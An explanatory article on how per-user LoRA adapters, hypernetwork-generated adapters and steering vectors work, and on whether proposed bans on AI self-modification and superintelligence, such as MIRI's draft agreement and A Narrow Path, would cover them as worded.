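# Per-user adapters on frozen base weights under bans on AI self-modification

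## What is a per-user adapter, and what stays frozen?

A per-user adapter is a small set of numbers that a developer makes from one person's or customer's data to change how a shared language model responds to them. The model's own weights stay frozen. A company can keep a single copy of the model, attach one adapter when Alice sends a message and another when Bob does, and detach each afterwards. The idea dates back to at least 2021. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early system from that year, UserAdapter, whose developers trained a short vector for each user without changing the underlying model.

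A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The constants in that calculation are the model's weights, also called parameters, and most of them are in large tables called weight matrices. Each layer of the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a weight matrix, which gives a new list for the next layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

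A model's weights are set by a training program, which runs the model on a text, measures how low a probability the model gave to the words that came next, and calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. It adjusts every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. Fine-tuning continues this process from a finished model, using a smaller and more specific body of text. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so it leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, each version takes another 350 gigabytes, which a company could manage for ten customers but hardly for a million.

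### How LoRA works

The usual way around this cost is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Take one weight matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input list x into an output list W₀x. Full fine-tuning would replace W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes exactly as big as W₀. LoRA builds ΔW out of two thin matrices instead. Matrix A has r rows and k columns, matrix B has d rows and r columns, and r is a small number such as 4 or 8. The layer then computes

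h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

In the second term, A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands them into a list as long as the base model's own output. The factor α/r scales this list before it is added to the base model's output, and the sum goes to the next layer. The developer chooses α. With α = 32 and r = 16, the product BAx is doubled. Dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when a developer tries a different rank.

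Training updates only A and B, although the error still has to travel back through the whole base model, because it appears at the end of the chain and A and B sit in the middle. W₀ stays fixed because of a setting in the training program, and it could be changed under a different setting. Developers like to freeze it because this saves memory. A training program normally keeps extra running statistics for every number it adjusts, and it needs none for frozen ones. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes this way.

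Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Any difference between the two models arises during training.

The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change a weight matrix's output. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying the row by the input gives one number, which measures how strongly a certain pattern is present. The adapter multiplies the column by that number and adds the result to the layer's output, so the shift is always along the same line, forwards or backwards, whatever the text. At rank 8 there are eight such pairs, and the shift can be any mixture of eight directions. The output of a matrix with 4,096 rows could in principle move in 4,096 independent directions.

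A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 is a convenient size for working out what this saves. It holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers and B has as many again, which makes 65,536, or 0.39 percent of the matrix. The count grows in step with the rank:

| Rank | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
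| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2,048 the saving has gone altogether, although the adapter still reaches only half of the directions.

An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which of the model's weight matrices the developer gives an A and a B. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention part of each layer, which relates each word to the others. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and two attention matrices per layer, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the model. Other developers adapt linear layers throughout the model, which would make a rank-4 adapter much larger.

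LoRA belongs to a family of methods called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), some of which change the base model. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, defines PEFT to include both methods that add a few new parameters and methods that update a small part of the existing ones. BitFit, which Hu and colleagues used as a comparison, is of the second kind. It trains only the model's existing biases, which are constants added after a multiplication. The term "PEFT" may therefore refer to a method that freezes the base or one that edits it slightly.

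### Merged and unmerged use

Once A and B exist, a developer can merge them into the base weights. The program computes W = W₀ + (α/r)BA once, stores the result in place of W₀ and runs the model as usual. The merged matrix is the same size and shape as W₀ and runs just as fast, and nothing in it distinguishes the base weights from the adapter's changes. To switch adapters, the program subtracts the old (α/r)BA, which recovers W₀ up to rounding, and adds the new one. A merged model can hold only one adapter at a time. Servers normally process requests in batches, and one merged matrix can't serve a batch from thirty users with thirty different adapters.

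In unmerged use, W₀, A and B stay separate. The server keeps the base weights in GPU memory and the adapters in a store, with one entry per user. When a request arrives with a user's identifier, the server fetches that user's A and B. It computes W₀x for the whole batch together, computes the small term BAx for each request with the right adapter, and adds the two. When the answer is complete, the server can drop the adapter and keep the base weights in memory. Hu and colleagues mentioned this approach in 2021 as possible when a little delay does not matter.

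Per-user adapters are appealing because they need little storage. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 need about 35 terabytes, while one GPT-3 with a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. At that size per adapter, 35 terabytes would hold a million adapters.

### Making an adapter personal

Developers can train a LoRA for a task, such as summarizing contracts, and give it to every user. They can also personalize a model without an adapter by putting the user's past messages into the prompt, but the model then has to process all that text again with every question. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the speed of this method with that of personal adapters on a model with 7 billion parameters. An answer took 462 milliseconds on average with the full history in the prompt, 36 with a personal adapter,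 and 32 with the base model alone.

The most direct method is to train an adapter for each user. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this One PEFT Per User in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They used Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, and the 100 users with the longest records in each of seven public datasets. The average record ranged from about 56 items for people who tag films to about 960 for people who rate products. They trained a separate LoRA on each user's record alone and kept the base frozen. They trained the adapter to give the user's answer when past items were questions and answers, and to predict the next word when they were plain text, such as old tweets. Personal modules like these are typically less than 1 percent of the base model's size.

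A base model is frozen only from a point the developer chooses. Before any personal training, Tan and colleagues trained a LoRA for the task on data from all the other users and merged it into the base. The weights that stayed fixed during the personal runs were therefore Llama-2 plus that earlier adapter.

One person with a good laptop can do such a run. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, built InMyStyle, a system that rewrites AI-edited prose toward its owner's style, and tried it on a single author. About 36 scientific papers gave 487 usable paragraphs. Three small local language models paraphrased each paragraph into machine prose, and the training program then taught rank-8 adapters to turn the paraphrase back into the original, counting errors only on the words the author had written. The training set had 1,242 pairs from 414 paragraphs. Everything ran on a laptop's graphics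 processor, with the base weights in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory, and the design keeps the author's documents on the machine.

Training a separate adapter for each user takes a lot of computing time when a service has millions of users. The Profile-to-PEFT paper reports that training one LoRA for one user took 20.44 seconds, and a user whose habits change needs another run. Profile-to-PEFT avoids these per-user runs by using a hypernetwork, a model that outputs the weights of another model's adapter.

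The base model condenses the user's history into a short written summary, and a search program adds the past interactions most relevant to the question. A separate, frozen model converts this profile into a fixed-length list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list and a label for a particular layer and matrix, and outputs an A and a B for that place. It does this for all the places in one pass, producing a full LoRA of the same shape as a trained one after 0.57 seconds. All the gradient descent happens beforehand, in a single training of the hypernetwork on many users' records, which took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. Tan and colleagues put the break-even point at 1,450 users.

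The adapter can differ from one question to the next because the profile includes history that the search program picked for the current question. "Per-user" is therefore a loose description, since the same person may use dozens of adapters in an afternoon. The server doesn't need to keep any of them.

Adapters that developers train separately also turn out to resemble one another. When Tan and colleagues compared 100 users' adapters, the cosine similarities (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) mostly lay between 0.4 and 0.7. That suggests that much of each adapter could be common property. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, took this a long way in September 2026 with a system called LatentPersonal. Its update to a weight matrix is

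ΔW = B diag(z) A

where A and B are the same for every user and z is a list of 16 numbers that belongs to one user. The notation diag(z) stands for a square matrix with those 16 numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In effect each number in z is a volume knob for one of the 16 shared directions. It can turn a direction up or down, or reverse it. The user's data cannot add a seventeenth.

To compute a user's code z, the system runs a few of the user's past exchanges through the frozen base model, averages the resulting internal numbers, and passes the average through a small encoder network. Developers train the encoder and the shared A and B together on many users. For each user, the encoder computes a code from 1 to 16 exchanges, and the training program scores the adapted model on four others. A and B are then fixed as well, so the system can compute a code for a new user without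 further training.

On one dataset, with a single past exchange, computing the code took 0.022 seconds, compared with 0.054 for Profile-to-PEFT and 0.372 for training a LoRA, which was a very short run because there was so little training data. With eight exchanges, computing the code took 0.068 seconds, and Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork was slightly faster. The methods differ more in how much the operator has to store. Every layer uses the same 16 numbers, so at two bytes each, a user's entire personal part is 32 bytes, and the data for a million users fits into 32 megabytes.

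### Adapters on phones

Android AICore, Google's system for running language models on Android devices, already gives apps access to a base model on the phone, and LoRA is the form of adaptation it supports, according to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers. The paper proposes going further by giving each owner a separate adapter.

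Limited memory is the obstacle to training an adapter on a phone. High-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything they run, the weights of one representative on-device language model take up 3.2 gigabytes even after compression, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than answering questions does. Augenstein and colleagues therefore train a hypernetwork once, on servers, and ship it to the phone. The hypernetwork generates a LoRA from samples of the owner's writing, so the phone never runs a training step. To save space, it processes those samples using the phone's own base model with an extra adapter attached. The phone does this once or at long intervals, stores the resulting LoRA, and can then delete the added parts of the hypernetwork.

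They tested the method on public collections of Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly articles, using models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. For a real product, they write, the hypernetwork should be trained on actual users' data under privacy protections, and they leave part of that work for later. They also expect it to work poorly for some people. A hypernetwork relies on what its training users had in common, so someone who writes like none of them is likely to get much benefit only from a personal training run. That is a reason to think the older method will stay in use, even though it takes more computation.

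### Where a self-modification ban comes in

A self-modification ban is a proposed rule that forbids or restricts AI systems whose parameters change through their own operation or after approval, though proposals differ in their wording. Such a rule is hard to apply to per-user adapters. An inspector could find the base weights unchanged after a week in which the company put a million new sets of parameters into use, none of which existed when the model was approved. In One PEFT Per User, a developer's training program produces these parameters, whereas in Profile-to-PEFT the system generates them during ordinary operation, possibly a new set for each question, without a training run. Whether the system has then modified itself depends on whether "the system" means only the base weights or all the parameters used to produce an answer.

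## Do the proposed bans cover adapters as they are worded?

The proposals closest to a self-modification ban come from campaigners and legislators who want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The word "adapter" does not appear in their main definitions and summaries, so whether an adapter is covered depends on broader terms such as "training run", "parameters" and "improve". One proposal can therefore cover an adapter that another does not.

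### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the articles.

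Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods or other kinds of search or learning, and gives fine-tuning as an example. It defines parameters as whatever specifies how information moves through a neural network, such as weights and biases.

An adapter's matrices A and B fit this definition, since they shape what each layer passes to the next and a training program optimizes them. The definition doesn't require the base weights to change, so a developer who freezes them and trains only the adapter has still conducted a training run. Merging the adapter later doesn't change this, because the training is over by then.

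Article II also has a separate definition, of "methods used to create frontier models", which matters for the agreement's limits on research. It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Even without this exclusion, the training rules wouldn't cover a company that puts Alice's old messages into the prompt, because the company isn't optimizing any parameters.

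The training limits depend on computation, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), and apply whether a person or an AI agent starts the run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without reporting the run or getting approval. Above that, the country must report the run in advance to an international technical agency, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. No run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

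The proposed agreement sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which covers any training run after a model's pre-training and any training on a model that existed before the agreement takes effect. Per-user adapters fall in this category. Scher and colleagues explain the lower ceiling by noting that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but could still prevent "large modifications".

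The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text. In this version, Article II has an identical definition of a training run, and Article IV has the same numbers but a milder procedure. A country reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and may treat 30 days of silence from the agency as approval.

### How much computation an adapter takes

For example, a base model might have 8 billion parameters, and a user's records might come to 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 English words. Most people would supply far less.

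Running the model forward takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the error back through the model takes about 2 more. Full fine-tuning needs another 2 to work out how each weight should change, but a developer who freezes the base can skip that step for nearly all of the parameters. The total for one adapter is therefore about

4 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

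This is about 1/312,500 of the amount that requires a report. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, could do it in 32 seconds at its full rated speed, although real training is slower. One user would need 312 billion tokens of records to reach the threshold. Even with a base model of 1 trillion parameters, all active for every token, the run takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/2,500 of the threshold. Several passes over the same records would multiply the compute by the number of passes, usually a handful.

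The agreement thus leaves the training of one person's adapter free of oversight. This appears to be intentional, since MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the computing thresholds were chosen to exclude most household and personal use. A scientist who trains a style adapter on a laptop is clearly engaged in personal use, but a company that trains adapters for its customers is harder to classify, because each adapter serves one person while the training is an industrial operation.

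The totals for such a company look very different if the runs count together:

| Users | Total computation | Limit reached if the runs count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | None |
| 312,500 | 10²² FLOP | Report and approval |
| 3,125,000 | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training |
| 31,250,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training |
| 100,000,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 times the post-training limit |

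These totals cover a single round. If the company retrains everyone's adapter each month, 100 million users would require about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year.

### Do separate runs add up?

Articles II and IV apply each limit to "any training run", in the singular, and contain no clause for adding runs together or period over which to total them. On the plainest reading, a company could train 100 million adapters without reporting any of them.

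The definition itself gives some support to the opposite reading, because its examples of training runs include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". In a hyperparameter search, a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings, such as the rank of an adapter, and keeps the best. So a single run, in the agreement's sense, can contain many separate trainings. A nightly job that produces a million adapters on one base model looks rather similar from the outside. But the trials in a search all contribute to choosing one model, whereas Bob's adapter has no effect on Alice's.

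The hardware rules are also evidence against reading the draft as adding training runs together. Article V requires countries to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and forbids them to split clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid this. The drafters evidently thought about this kind of evasion, but they wrote no similar rule for training runs. A lawyer might infer that they left runs out on purpose, but it could equally be an oversight, since they call the draft illustrative and leave much of the detail to later annexes.

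Treating the runs separately seems the better reading because it also fits the purpose of the bans. If they aim to prevent large modifications to powerful models, a million small changes for a million people do not amount to one, as long as nobody combines them.

Combining them is easy, though. A developer can train an adapter with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, merge it, train another on the merged model, and so on. After 100 rounds the model has received 9 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, nine times the limit, and no single run was large enough to report. One PEFT Per User used a harmless version of this sequence, merging a task adapter into the base model before training the personal adapters. The missing clause is therefore a more serious problem for successive changes to a single model than for adapters that are kept separate.

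A clause that simply added up all of a company's runs would close this gap, but it would greatly reduce customers' privacy. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the country must give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data. With per-user adapters, that data is what customers have written, which may include medical questions and private letters. Scher and colleagues provide for access logs and protection against copying, and they specifically mention personal and health information. Even so, a company with 312,500 customers would have to open all of their records to foreign inspectors because of a total to which each customer contributed little.

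Even without such a clause, inspectors would notice training on this scale. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, can perform about 10²² FLOP in a week, enough to train roughly 300,000 adapters. Training 100 million adapters in a month would take about 1,250 H100s running at full speed, which would have to be in a monitored facility. According to MIRI, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify how its chips are being used. The company might then have to prove that its millions of small jobs were not parts of one large job, which could be harder than showing that each job was legal.

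The agency could settle this question later. It may propose changes to the technical definitions, and its head may change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. The agency may also exempt activities that its head considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. The examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not personalization, although the agency could exempt that too.

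### Adapters from a hypernetwork

The definition of a training run is harder to apply to Profile-to-PEFT, in which a hypernetwork outputs a user's adapter directly. Training the hypernetwork is a training run. It took 27,167 seconds, and even eight H100s at full speed would perform only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold. It is less clear whether another training run occurs each time the finished hypernetwork produces an adapter.

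A training run has to "optimize" parameters, and in ordinary English a hypernetwork doesn't do that when it generates an adapter. It calculates the new parameters, A and B, in one pass, much as a language model calculates the next word, without measuring error or comparing alternatives.

A regulator could reply that the optimization happened earlier, when the developers trained the hypernetwork to produce adapters that suit the users' records. A separate training run for each user would have had the same goal. On this view, the phrase "other search/learning methods" covers the whole arrangement, including the final pass.

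But this argument also applies to prompting. A language model that reads Alice's old messages and imitates her style is also using an ability it acquired in training. If every use of a learned ability to adapt were a training run, ordinary conversation would often count as one. The hypernetwork differs from a prompt in that it outputs parameters, and a drafter who wanted to cover it would have to refer to that output. The wording "any process that sets or changes an AI's parameters" would cover the hypernetwork, but it would also cover an engineer who merges an adapter or rounds the weights to save memory.

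Whether generating an adapter counts as training makes no practical difference under the agreement's present limits, because an individually trained adapter is free of oversight anyway. It would matter if governments added runs together. A company near the limit could then switch from training adapters to generating them, and its total would stop growing on the narrow reading, which excludes generation, or grow slowly on the wide one. Generating one adapter took 0.57 seconds, in which an H100 could perform at most 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so it would take about 18 million adapters to reach the reporting threshold. The same question applies to LatentPersonal's 16-number codes, which take even less computation.

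### Research on adapter methods

Even if people may freely train adapters, research into better ways of training them might be restricted. *Article VIII*, from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict research on topics that include improvements to frontier methods that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and training methods optimized for consumer hardware. An international body would decide which of this research to forbid and which only to monitor.

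LoRA would probably have counted as restricted research when it was new, since it cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 by more than two-thirds. Google's work on adapters for phones is efficiency research aimed at consumer hardware, though the phone only generates the adapter and the training happens on servers. A laptop owner who uses an existing method is not doing restricted research, but a graduate student who finds a way to halve the memory needed for training might be.

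MIRI's summary describes the same article more narrowly. In this version, the article restricts training methods for general-purpose systems only if they would significantly advance those systems toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop them. Distributed training and more efficient AI chips are still restricted topics, but the agreement explicitly permits research that neither advances general AI toward superintelligence nor undermines verification. Most work on personal style would probably be permitted under this version. The difference between the two wordings matters much more to adapter developers than the FLOP thresholds do.

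### *A Narrow Path* and "No AIs improving AIs"

In 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. One of its safety conditions, "No AIs improving AIs", comes closer to a literal ban on self-modification than any of the other proposals. The condition is meant to prevent a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise.

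The condition rules out a major role for AI in research or development that improves AI. It allows small contributions, such as correcting typos in a programmer's code, but prohibits a language model from training itself by optimizing its own parameters. To avoid covering all software, the plan limits the rule to "found systems", meaning programs that developers arrive at through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. Neural networks are found systems, but spreadsheet programs are not.

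In One PEFT Per User, a training program changes the adapter. Engineers wrote that program by hand, so it isn't a found system, even though the model it works on is one. The condition doesn't apply because no AI is improving an AI. In Profile-to-PEFT, the hypernetwork is a found system, and it produces every number in an adapter for another found system, so its role would be hard to call minor.

The MIRI agreement gives almost the opposite result. Its definition plainly covers the trained adapter but probably does not cover the generated one. Alice might get similar answers from either adapter and be unable to tell which kind she was using.

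Other arrangements are in between. Training the laptop system that learns its owner's style required paraphrases written by three small language models, but a person designed and ran the procedure, so it is unclear whether those models played a "major role".

The meaning of "improving" is just as uncertain. An adapter that gives Alice answers closer to her taste has improved the model for Alice. But it hasn't made the model better at AI research and plays no part in building the next hypernetwork, so there is no loop. The condition would therefore cover the adapter if read literally, but not if read in light of its purpose.

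Soon after the plan appeared, critics objected that the rule was too broad. Nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems, so the term narrows the rule much less than it first seems to. Critics also doubted that anyone could enforce the distinction between major and minor contributions. Programmers often let an assistant write a whole function and then edit it, and AI companies would have good reason to call such help minor. The rule would then be either too strict for governments to adopt or too loose to achieve anything. Some critics thought the condition was unnecessary, arguing that the threat of an accidental intelligence explosion is disputed and that other measures would deal better with malicious developers.

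Gideon Daniel Giftson T reached a similar conclusion about the whole plan in an entry for a policy research contest in June 2025, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. He reported that he had to correct vague definitions before he could test the policies, and that the policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound.

Per-user adapters support the complaint about breadth more than the one about major and minor roles. The hypernetwork's role is clear enough, but the wording includes no test of how much, or in what respect, the second AI has to improve. It therefore puts a phone that generates an adapter to match its owner's writing in the same category as a system that designs its own successor.

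### Statements and bills

The best-known public statement on the subject does not mention adapters or changes to weights in general. In it, the Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to *Superintelligence ban*, an online encyclopedia article. The demand concerns an outcome, so someone would still have to decide which technical steps lead to it.

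In Britain, ControlAI has drafted a bill that would ban superintelligence and "monitor and restrict the precursors" to it (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who was due to present it on 8 September (MLex, 2026), has since introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). How it would affect adapters depends on the meaning of "precursors". If a precursor is a model above some level of ability, the bill would not cover an adapter for a weaker model. If it is a technique that could lead to self-improvement, the bill might cover hypernetworks.

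One American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, mentions self-modification. According to LegisLetter's online summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would set up a program to assess advanced AI. Among other things, the program would have to examine systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most fields, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. The bill treats self-modification as one sign of a dangerous system, to be assessed along with the others, and does not make it an offense in itself. An adapter that a company trains to match Alice's taste has little in common with that description. The bill also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times what 100 million adapters would take in the example above, so a personalized model would most likely be covered because of its base model.

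Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter ban, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In their summary of the bill, they define superintelligence to include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks, but do not mention fine-tuning, adapters or self-modification.

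The phrase about easy modification still matters, because a LoRA is one of the easiest ways to modify a model. If a small adapter could raise a base model to the forbidden level, the base model would count as superintelligence even if no one had made that adapter. A company could then break the law by deploying a base model that had never shown the forbidden abilities, and a promise to load only harmless personal adapters would be no defense. How likely this is depends on how much a small adapter can improve a model and on what a court would consider easy.

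Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written its rules. Their summary leaves open whether the pause covers routine adapter training for existing customers. Violating the pause or the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies, so a business that trains adapters every night would need to know whether the pause applies to it before the law took effect.

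## Is adding an adapter the same as changing the weights?

Adding an adapter is arithmetically the same as changing the weights. If the developer folds LoRA's scaling factor into B, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, which equals (W₀ + BA)x. Suppose the rows of W₀ are (2, 0) and (0, 1), B is the column (1, 0), A is the row (0, 1) and the input x is (3, 4). The base matrix gives (6, 4). Multiplying x by A gives 4, and multiplying that by B gives (4, 0), so the layer's output is (6, 4) + (4, 0) = (10, 4). Merging the adapter into the base matrix produces a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which also turns (3, 4) into (10, 4).

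Apart from rounding, Alice gets the same answers whether or not her adapter is merged into the base weights, but an inspector who checks the files would see a difference. A common check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. The fingerprint of the base weights matches the original if the adapter is kept separate, and no longer matches after merging. But the check only establishes what is in that one file, and the server may be combining it with any of a million adapters.

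Any full fine-tune can also be written as an adapter. Suppose a company fully fine-tunes a model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, which leaves a table of differences, ΔW, for each matrix. If the company sets B = ΔW and makes A the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, then BA is exactly ΔW. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adapter has rank 4,096 and contains 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix itself. That wastes storage, but disk space is cheap compared with training. A ban that exempted every change stored as an adapter, whatever its rank, would therefore exempt all full fine-tuning.

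### Removal and isolation

The argument for treating adapters differently is that the operator can remove them, and each one affects only one user. If Alice's adapter makes the model misbehave, the operator can delete it. The base model is unchanged, and Bob's answers were never affected. A company that retrains its only copy of a model on everyone's messages can't go back to the original, and the retraining can affect every user's answers.

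Full fine-tuning is as reversible as adding an adapter if the operator saves a copy of the weights first, because it can reload that copy later. The operator could also fine-tune a separate full copy for each user, which would protect one user from another's data as well as adapters do. Reversibility and isolation therefore depend on how the operator keeps its files.

After an operator merges an adapter into the base weights, subtracting BA may not restore them exactly, because the results are rounded. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Because the format has finer steps just below 1, subtracting 0.003 later leaves the weight at about 0.9961 instead of 1. Exact recovery after a merge therefore requires a saved copy of the base weights, as it does after full fine-tuning.

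Even if this objection is right, adapters still differ in cost. They are so much smaller than full copies that an operator can afford to keep millions of changes separate and undo them one at a time. If the operator has instead trained one shared model on everyone's messages, restoring the old copy removes what the model learned from Alice along with what it learned from Bob. Being able to undo changes separately is a good practical reason to prefer adapters, but it doesn't justify a legal category based on the word "adapter". A regulator could instead require that operators be able to restore the approved weights and remove one user's influence without disturbing the others.

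Deleting an adapter also doesn't undo its past effects. If Alice's adapted model wrote code that is now running, the code stays. If the company used the adapted model's answers to train its next base model, some of the adapter's influence may have passed into weights that everyone shares. For a ban meant to stop AI systems from changing their successors, that influence matters more than whether the adapter file still exists.

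### When are the weights frozen?

The stored base can change while a developer truthfully describes it as frozen. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Merge-then-Adapt, a method for users with too little data to train a good adapter from scratch. It first groups existing users with similar histories, picks the most active person in each group as an "anchor user", and trains a LoRA on that person's records.

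Suppose Alice then joins the service, and the two anchor users whose histories most resemble hers are Carol and Dan. The program blends their adapters in proportion to the resemblance. With similarity scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Carol's adapter gets 57 percent of the weight and Dan's gets 43 percent. The program merges the blend into the base weights and freezes the result. Finally it trains a new adapter, of rank 4 for example, on Alice's own few records. If M is the blend, each adapted layer computes

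h = (W₀ + M)x + BAx

and only A and B change during Alice's training run.

An inspector could take a fingerprint of the weights before the merge, after the merge and after Alice's training run. The second and third would match, confirming that the weights were frozen while the company trained on Alice's data, but the first would differ from both. One PEFT Per User also merged an adapter into the base before the personal runs, but that adapter was trained on pooled data from many people. Here, the frozen weights contain what the program learned from two particular customers, and they differ from one new user to the next.

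Li and colleagues describe the merge as irreversible. The company could still reload the original model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Alice's adapter was trained on top of the merged weights and might work badly without them. The merge also means that users' adapters are no longer isolated from each other. If Carol closes her account and the company deletes her adapter, part of it remains in the weights that serve Alice.

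Developers have a reason to work this way, because the method did better than a separate adapter for each user on five public personalization tasks, with test users who had short histories. The average error in predicting a person's product ratings, for instance, fell from 0.243 to 0.198. But the company could get the same answers without changing the base file, by running the unmerged blend alongside Alice's adapter. A ban on changing the base file would therefore prohibit merging the blend but allow running it separately. A ban that requires "frozen" weights should at least specify which weights, for example by the fingerprint of the version the regulator approved.

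### From adapters to prompts

Since the file is a poor guide, a drafter might restrict any change in how the model turns text into answers, however that change is stored. That rule would cover both merged and unmerged adapters, but also much that people don't usually consider self-modification.

One small step away from LoRA is a trained bias, as in BitFit. The layer computes Wx + b, and the developer trains only the bias b. A steering vector is a list of constants, s, that a program adds to the numbers passing between layers. If the program adds it directly after this calculation, the result is

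(Wx + b) + s = Wx + (b + s)

so a steering vector s has the same effect as raising the bias by s. Many current models, including Llama, have no biases in these places. There b is zero and the steering vector acts as a new bias.

Developers used to make steering vectors without training. They ran a model on contrasting prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. Now they often train the vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems. They call the vectors "layer-wise biases" and stress that all the original weights stay unchanged.

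Steering vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 66 percent to 87 percent, the same as full fine-tuning and slightly above a rank-4 LoRA, which reached 85. On the version of the model without instruction training, the vectors reached 70 percent, the LoRA 74 and full fine-tuning 76. So a steering vector can have about as large an effect as an adapter, at least on this kind of task.

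A steering vector is exactly equivalent to a bias only if it is the same at every position in the text and nothing rescales the result of adding it. Some versions of *SALSA* (2026), a method for models that process speech, break both conditions. SALSA trains steering vectors on transcribed recordings with all the model's parameters frozen, then rescales each steered activation vector to its original magnitude so that only its direction changes. In the language part of the model, it steers only the positions that carry audio. No fixed bias would do exactly the same thing, but that doesn't seem to make the method less of a modification.

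A trained change can even be outside the network. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's final scores for each possible next word. The paper reports that such a list can improve accuracy a little or make answers shorter, depending on what the training rewards. A customer can train one without access to the weights.

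A learned prefix is closer to a prompt. In prompt tuning, a training program adjusts a few extra lists of numbers that go in front of the lists representing the user's text. These extra lists needn't correspond to any words, so nobody could type the resulting prompt. Prefix tuning adds similar lists inside the model's layers.

LatentPersonal's user codes are harder to classify. They scale the directions of a shared LoRA, so they change the effective weights. But every other number in the network is fixed, which makes a code look like an input. Chen and colleagues also built a version on prompt tuning, so the same approach to personalization can be implemented with or without changing any weight matrix.

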